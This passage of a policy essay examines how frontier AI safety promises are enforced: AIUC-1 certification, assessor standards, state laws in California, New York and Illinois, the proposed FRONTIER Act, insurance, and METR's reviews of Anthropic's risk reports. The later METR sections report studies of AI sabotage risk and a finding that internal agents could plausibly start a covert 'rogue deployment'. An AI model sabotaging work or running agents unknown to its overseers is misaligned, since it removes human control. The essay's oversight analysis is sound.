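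AIUC-1 comes closer to a test that a product can fail. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, developed it for businesses that sell or use such agents. Rune Kvist, a founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that agents could get better insurance terms if they pass, much as cars with airbags do. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, certification involves thousands of hostile test scenarios based on real incidents, and AIUC repeats the testing every quarter. The tests cover problems such as leaked data, false answers and unsafe use of software tools, which happen often enough for testers to count them.

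The standard requires much less on catastrophic harm. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control under which companies "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. Read literally, the control could be met with documentation alone. The tests also examine products in use, so they usually come after the developer of the underlying model has decided to release it.

AIUC has several roles that could conflict. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it helps clients fix gaps before the tests. It then runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron, which it also audited, is a warning about combining these roles. But an insurer has a reason to be strict that Andersen lacked, because it has to pay when a product it insures causes a covered loss.

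### Standards for the assessors

AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The requirements are meant to ensure that these bodies are competent, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends professional associations that would investigate complaints against assessors and expel those who break the rules.

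These standards apply to assessors, so a model can't fail them. They could still delay a release if the developer needed an assessor to release the model and every qualified assessor refused to work under conditions worse than the standards require. At present, a developer can often look for a less demanding assessor.

Governments have begun to agree on methods of measurement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives best practice from a group of nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, draw out the model's full abilities and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

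But its scope excludes the interpretation of results, attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much it helps people do a task. A release decision about a dangerous model would probably depend on these.

| Standard | Can a model fail it? | Method of measurement | Author | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Yes, but the company sets the pass mark | State-of-the-art tests that the company selects, plus outside evaluation with two exceptions | Experts whom the Commission appointed | The Commission for the Code, the company for its own limits |
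| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, only an organisation can | Audit of the management system | ISO's experts | ISO |
| AIUC-1 | A product can, mainly on everyday harms | Hostile test scenarios, repeated every quarter | AIUC | AIUC |
| AEF-1 | No, only an evaluation can | None for danger; it sets the conditions for testing | AI Evaluator Forum | AI Evaluator Forum |

### Who should set the pass mark

Most leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work. Assessors can confirm the developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how thorough the assessment is, and the assessors cannot veto the release.

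The Forum is right that internal teams know their models best, that few outsiders can do the work well, and that assessors' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. These are reasons to train more assessors and agree on common methods, not to let the developer decide whether an outsider assesses a model at all.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack credibility. Nobody would accept a business setting the standards for its own financial audit, and the paper warns that the Forum could leave developers in control of AI standards. It is almost as critical of fixed government rules. ChatGPT gained two new underlying models and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have been inadequate. A numerical limit also gives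 companies a reason to get as close to it as they can.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, modeled partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and issues guidance when new questions arise. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would have a say. The board would combine lasting principles with detailed rules that it could revise quickly. It would also define tests that an AI system must pass before its development or release can continue.

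Such a board would be an outside body that writes the rules and has an orderly way to change them. Its independence is less certain, because Manheim and colleagues leave its funding and structure to later negotiations that would include the developers. They also concede that the board would not by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its overseer. Accounting rules bind listed companies because securities regulators enforce them, and an AI board would need similar backing.

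In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more direct power in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. Developers would provide most of its funding. The body would test models for cyber, biological and other dangers, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", the most capable models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

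On paper, this final stage would meet all four conditions for a binding standard. The first stage is much weaker, because developers would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) reported this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could share a model five days before release and still comply. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the procedure had proved itself. If the developers had a large say, they could keep the scheme voluntary by finding fault with the tests. A board with an independent majority would make that harder, and Hassabis favours one, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

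TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI soon expressed support. Rivals may welcome a common test because it assures each that the others face the same delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies were planning their own authority by late September. It would also be modelled on FINRA. But FINRA has power over brokers largely because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Without similar government backing, developers could leave the new authority whenever complying with its verdicts became expensive, and it might achieve no more than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did in its first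 decade.

### Checking procedure when nobody can measure the danger

Whoever writes the standard will have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model completes 35 of the 100 tasks in the invented rule. To turn this score into a risk, someone must estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, how often the model's help would make the difference, and how many people would die. If two careful experts differ by a factor of ten on each estimate, their answers could differ by a factor of a thousand. An author who cannot say how much risk is too much will tend to describe what a careful company does, such as running tests, keeping records and naming the people responsible.

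Such a standard can still expose false claims. Manheim and colleagues compare AI audits with financial ones. A company whose debts exceed its assets passes its audit if its accounts are accurate, because the auditor's job is to establish the facts and report false statements. An assessor can likewise check whether a developer ran the tests it listed, on the model it released, and got the scores it reported, without judging how dangerous the model is. The EU Code makes this easier by requiring companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. A developer that invented a result would have to forge these records too, and more of its staff would probably know about the fraud.

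These checks make it harder to hide a breach, but they do little about lenient interpretation. The statement "we judged the risk to be acceptable" is true whenever the company made that judgment. A procedural standard is most useful when it requires developers to make claims that could be proved false. For example, a re-test can disprove a company's claim that its model completes fewer than 30 of the 100 tasks, but no test can disprove its description of the risk as "moderate".

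Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report the faults they find even if the developer fixes them before release. A developer that repairs each fault the auditor finds can end up with a clean report on a model that still has similar faults nobody tested for. If the auditor publishes the first result too, outsiders can see what the developer's own tests missed.

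## Laws, contracts and insurance that make a promise harder to drop

A standard can define what counts as failure, but penalties for failure have to come from a law, a contract or an insurer. Legislators in three American states have begun to set such penalties for developers of the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. So far, the state laws mostly penalize companies for openly breaking a promise. They do much less to stop a company from rewriting the promise, and none lets an outsider halt the release of a dangerous model.

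### State laws that hold a company to its own framework

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their main duties apply to developers whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one and how it uses outside evaluators.

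| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers at AI developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
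| Official who can block a dangerous model | None | None | None |

An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act went further, requiring a yearly independent audit and prohibiting a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 has neither provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The signed version also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level. California's AI policy working group had recommended outside audits, but the state's legislature left them out too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

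The fines are tiny compared with what a release can earn. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million a company might gain by releasing a model early. The laws probably deter open breaches more by exposing them than by fining companies. Employees in California and Illinois can report a breach with some protection from retaliation, and a court's finding that a company broke its own rules could drive away customers and staff. Under the penalty section of the bill the Illinois General Assembly passed, the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that fails to follow its framework even if nobody has been harmed. Private citizens cannot sue.

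### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's main section, which includes a duty to follow the developer's own framework. The auditor must have technical expertise and access to all the material it reasonably needs. It then reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.

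The company chooses and pays the auditor. The audit rules prohibit either from having a financial interest in the other, and they prohibit payment that depends on the result. But they don't stop the company from replacing a strict auditor the next year, so an auditor can still be rewarded for a favourable report with the next contract, as auditors in Gujarat were before the reforms.

The auditor's report goes first to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives these officials access only "with redactions", although National Law Review reports that they get the full report. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify what it removes.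 Officials who doubt a redaction therefore have to judge it mainly from the company's explanation.

A more basic limitation is that the auditor checks the company's conduct against the company's own framework. If the framework allows a maximum score of 30 on a dangerous-task test and the company releases a model that scores 35, the auditor should report a violation. But if the company raises the maximum to 40 before the release, the auditor should report that it complied.

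The act does little to prevent such a change. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could change the limit on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish both on March 31. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, so outsiders might notice the change earlier. Kydland and Prescott recommended the opposite order, in which a rule change takes effect only after a long delay. California's law has the same 30-day clause.

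The laws still take away some freedom, because a large developer can no longer go without a framework, omit topics on the statutory list or keep a material change secret. Companies that already publish every revision, as Anthropic does, lose little, but companies that disclose less have to change more.

A company can also limit the law's reach by choosing which promises to put in the document the law requires it to publish. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Critics objected that this kept the company's most prominent promises out of the legally binding text. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

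The criticism is partly fair, because readers may assume that the law covers the promises they have heard about. But a company that risked a fine for missing any of its safety goals would probably set fewer goals or word them more vaguely, as Cukierman and colleagues' argument would predict. Having two documents is reasonable if the company tells readers which promises the law can enforce. Illinois law helps a little by banning developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The ban seems to cover voluntary policies too, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

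### Private verifiers with a government licence

State audits let the company decide how much safety is enough. Several scholars want the government to set the required level of safety and license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether developers meet it.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to two people. Gillian Hadfield developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to public goals. Dean Ball proposed a related scheme called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his scheme into model legislation. Supporters argue that developers understand AI models better than legislators do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas competing private verifiers can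 keep improving their methods.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from tort liability (lawsuits by people they had harmed) if they voluntarily met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a milder version that year as part of a broad AI law. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot lasting several years, and their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it.

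Giving certified companies legal protection can weaken their incentive to be careful. In the invented example of a release that adds a 1% chance of disaster, the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. If a certificate capped its loss at $5 billion, the expected loss would fall to $50 million, and releasing would become more attractive. The verifier's checks would have to prevent enough harm to make up for this. Such a certificate would also be worth buying even if no one trusted it, like the "regulatory licenses" that Jeon and Lovo describe.

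### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and report serious incidents.
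- A large developer must also follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. This tier starts at $1 billion of spending on AI development and $50 million of revenue over three years.
- A very large developer must also retain a licensed IVO. This tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue over three years.

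The federal minimum would make it harder for a company to escape a promise by amending it. A developer could rewrite its framework at short notice, but the framework would still have to meet requirements set by an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The effect depends on how strict those requirements are, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write them.

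The IVO has a broader job than the Illinois auditor because it must judge whether the framework itself is adequate. Under the bill, protection is adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable report from the government. This removes one of the ways to shop for ratings that Bolton and colleagues described. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If officials did this often and without warning, it would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat.

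To get a licence, an IVO must submit its testing methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if its methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence, or if models it verified turn out to lack adequate protection. In the last case, it can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer did not act. This rule is sensible because it rewards an IVO for putting unwelcome findings in writing. But like the "vigilant" payments in the model by Bova and colleagues, it works only if someone eventually discovers what the IVO missed.

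The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulation, which must at least cover disclosure of funding and checks on staff and leaders. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice. But the developer chooses its own licensed IVO, and the bill sets no minimum time before the developer may switch to another. In the invented table of exit costs, the promise held only once the company had to keep the same assessor for two years.

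An IVO also can't stop a release, and the developer doesn't need a favourable IVO report before releasing a model. If an IVO finds that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak for the benefits to outweigh the risk, but sees no sign of an impending attack, it reports the weakness and recommends a remedy. Within 14 days, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has a week to give its opinion. The developer can sell the model throughout, unless later regulations force it to make the correction.

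The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day are much larger than the state fines, but they apply to duties such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and answering its reports. A single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, still well below the $500 million gain in the example.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and appeal to the courts.

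Such an order could bind a company, because defying it for 90 days could cost up to $900 million and a wilful violation would be a crime. It also covers altered versions of the model and the company's affiliates, which closes some loopholes. But "imminent" is a hard test to meet, because a model may raise the risk of a biological attack for years before anybody can show that one is about to happen. When protection is inadequate but catastrophe isn't imminent, the bill relies mostly on publicity and pressure from officials.

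### Objections to paid verifiers

An objection raised in the AI Frontiers essay is that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, which gives the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Evidence from credit ratings, car inspections and factory audits supports this concern, though the effects were often small.

Supporters of the bill reply that the licence would keep an IVO honest. Fathom, which has promoted IVOs from the start, emphasizes that every verifier would have to apply one public standard and could lose its licence if its work proved unreliable. Strausz's theory of honest certification supports part of this reply, since an IVO with a valuable licence has future income to lose. But the theory also assumes that someone soon detects false certificates.

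The bill weakens the reply by protecting IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could win only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that an IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, a small organization might never enter the business, because an honest mistake could leave it owing billions of dollars. But the protection also removes a penalty that would help offset an IVO's incentive to please its clients.

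Congress could keep private verifiers and still answer much of the objection by having the Under Secretary assign an IVO to each developer for a fixed term and collect the fee from the developer. Assignment, central payment and re-checks worked in combination in Gujarat, and the results there support this change more than they support the bill as introduced.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, makes a different objection, that IVOs' judgements would be subjective. To apply the bill's definition of adequate protection, an IVO must compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of mass deaths, and honest experts could easily disagree. A developer might then face a costly demand based mainly on one assessor's values, or it might choose the IVO whose values suit it best.

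Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can adapt as models change. This flexibility is an advantage, but it only partly answers TechNet's objection, since flexible methods don't determine how much risk is acceptable. The government could at least publish how it wants verifiers to weigh common cases.

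Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that a government agency should do the reviews. An agency would not depend on fees from developers who could switch to another reviewer, and it would answer to the courts and Congress for its value judgements. But it would have to hire experts whom AI companies pay very well. Political leaders could also pressure it, and it might hand much of the work back to the companies, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing. A mixed system may be more practical, with private experts running the tests and public officials deciding what the results mean for a release.

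### The case for power to block a release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this kind of public power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argues that laws requiring only transparency made sense while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because rules that went further might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. He thinks this has changed, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure.

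Amodei compares the most capable models to aircraft, which need technical testing before they may carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test each large model for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable. It could use this power only for these four dangers, and the proposal calls for safeguards against political favouritism.

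A law of this kind would also address the problem of rivals, because every developer would face the same test. Anthropic cited that problem when it dropped its unilateral promise in February, so its support for a common rule is at least consistent. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing on measurement, because regulators know a great deal about why planes crash and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An official with the power to block a release would still have to decide on uncertain evidence, but companies already do so now, and they have more to gain from approving the release.

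A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require less than the essay proposed. Politico published the confidential text in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

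| | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model or company? | A government agency or authorized private testers | Evaluators without a licence | A licensed IVO, for very large developers |
| How bad must the risk be to block a model? | Unacceptable | Imminent and catastrophic | Imminent and catastrophic |
| Who must act first? | The government | The government, by persuading a court | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |

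If the government needed a court's approval before acting and the court took six weeks to decide, a company could earn revenue from a dangerous model in the meantime, and a developer that published the model's weights could never take them back. But requiring approval first protects companies from a minister who wants to punish a political opponent. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are a reasonable compromise because they expire quickly and the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing.

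A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill, which applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. But two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model it had not released.

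None of these federal bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and it targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. A developer could then have followed a weaker federal rule instead of a strict state one. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

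*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the president is a Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

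### Promises to attorneys general and customers

OpenAI has already made one set of binding promises about releases. In 2025 it wanted to restructure its business, which a nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. That October, both agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions.

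Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out the main terms for OpenAI in a public statement. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

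These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly abolishing the committee or taking away its power, which the state AI laws don't do. The attorneys general also have a duty to protect the nonprofit's mission, so they have less reason than a paid auditor to excuse a breach. But the conditions guarantee only that the committee can stop a release, and its members still decide whether to do so. They serve a nonprofit that owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so the nonprofit also gains financially when the company does well. The company can still change the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework without an attorney general's consent.

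Large customers could write similar conditions into their contracts. National Law Review advises companies that buy AI services to negotiate for audit summaries, safety reports and prompt notice of incidents. A bank or a government department could go further and reserve the right to cancel if a developer weakened its framework or released a model against an assessor's advice. If customers who paid the developer $2 billion a year had that right, weakening the framework would become much more expensive.

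The two parties to a contract can agree to change it, which is the weakness Schelling saw in the house buyer's bet. A customer that wants the new model as much as the developer wants to sell it has little reason to hold the developer to it. A clause that gave the decision to several customers, or to an outside trustee, would be harder to negotiate away. Customers would also have to care about harm to strangers, which most contracts don't cover.

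### Liability for false statements

A company that misdescribes its safety practices can be sued under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave it many more investors who could bring such suits.

Courts have applied consumer law to companies' claims about their own conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court let a suit go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled. A developer that advertised a test it had never run could face a similar suit, and an outside auditor's records could prove that the developer's statement was false.

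Suing over a promise about the future is much harder. A statement of intention is generally false only if the speaker did not hold that intention at the time, so a company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind has usually not lied. Courts also treat many corporate principles as aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the code did not guarantee that everyone would follow it. Courts would probably treat Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap similarly, since the company openly describes the roadmap's goals as less than hard commitments.

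This kind of liability therefore penalizes a company for secretly breaking a promise but almost never for openly changing it. It can even encourage vagueness, because a company that promises less has fewer statements to defend. Investor lawsuits are also a poor way to protect public safety, because investors can recover money only if they lost some, and breaking a safety promise may make a company more profitable.

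### Making developers buy insurance

As an alternative to IVOs, the essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance for harm their models might do. The insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that wrongly judged a model to be safe would have to pay for the resulting harm.

The amount of cover determines whether this would change a release decision. In the earlier example, the release adds a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, and waiting would cost the company $1 billion. If the law required $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $200 million and the company would release. If it required the full $200 billion, the premium would be $2 billion and the company would wait. The premium exceeds the cost of waiting only if the law requires more than $100 billion of cover.

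No insurer could easily provide that much. Federal law makes American nuclear operators responsible for one another's accidents, and their combined cover is about $16 billion. If an insurer sold more cover than it could pay for, bankruptcy would limit its loss, just as it would limit the developer's. AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, needed a government rescue in 2008 after guaranteeing more mortgage investments than it could afford to cover. A law would therefore have to regulate insurers' reserves, and the government might still have to cover the largest losses.

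Developers could shop for insurers too, and the one that most underestimated the danger would offer the lowest price. This is less of a problem for small, frequent harms, because an insurer that underprices them soon loses money and corrects its prices. AIUC's certificates for AI agents concentrate on these harms. A careless insurer of catastrophes could collect premiums for many years before discovering its mistake.

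Many insurers currently prefer avoiding AI risks to pricing them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. These exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of what cover for a leading developer would cost. But if the law required insurance and nobody would sell it, a developer could not lawfully release its model. Insurers could then block releases, a power no legislature had openly voted to give them, and companies would press the government to lower the required cover or provide the insurance itself.

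## Outside assessors at work inside AI companies

Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028. So far, outside assessors have mostly worked inside American AI companies by invitation, and the companies have had a say in how long the assessors stayed, what they saw and what they could publish.

### How much an assessor has to take on trust

Some of these assessors spent a few days reading records, while others spent months with internal data. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such work. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026, and the scale comes from its founding paper, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for:

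- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted, and covers the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any serious deception by the company.

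Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of early 2026 at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work would be graded on the scale.

A company can change a model or its safeguards the week after an auditor leaves, so a long stay alone does not produce lasting confidence. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. They propose combining occasional deep assessments with automated monitoring and with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

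### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most of the published cases involve METR. Updates on METR's website include eight assessments of AI companies' models, systems or reports between March and November 2026.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had written. METR also conceded that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

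In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Its next review, in May, was much harsher. METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

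That section rested largely on evidence the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other joint work but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Unlike public readers, METR could compare the public and private versions of the next risk report, published in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as the Associated Press reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

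METR's reviews of the two sections on automated research came out in May and November, each more than two months after the report it examined. The reviews could improve the next report, but they came too late to affect any decision Anthropic had already based on the report under review.

METR also studied several rivals together for its first Frontier Risk Report. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human knowing. Rivals that will not give each other such access had thus given it to the same outsider, as a conditional promise between them would require.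 But METR was looking for risks, not checking whether each company had kept a promise to the others.

### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's deepest study of a single company ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of this was due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its access (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

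METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

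The estimate could be wrong because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may be where AI improves fastest, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times as more data arrived. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

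Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR's was higher because its inside access let it include models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at its old pace.

But readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts and whether a conclusion depended on them. METR wrote that the cuts force the public to rely on its judgement more than METR considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder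 to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

This second reason has some force, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. How much a redaction matters also depends on what it hides. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the cuts included details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and METR employee Lucas Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic study, the cuts removed much of the basis for the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could check the reasoning without making the method public, while Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report.

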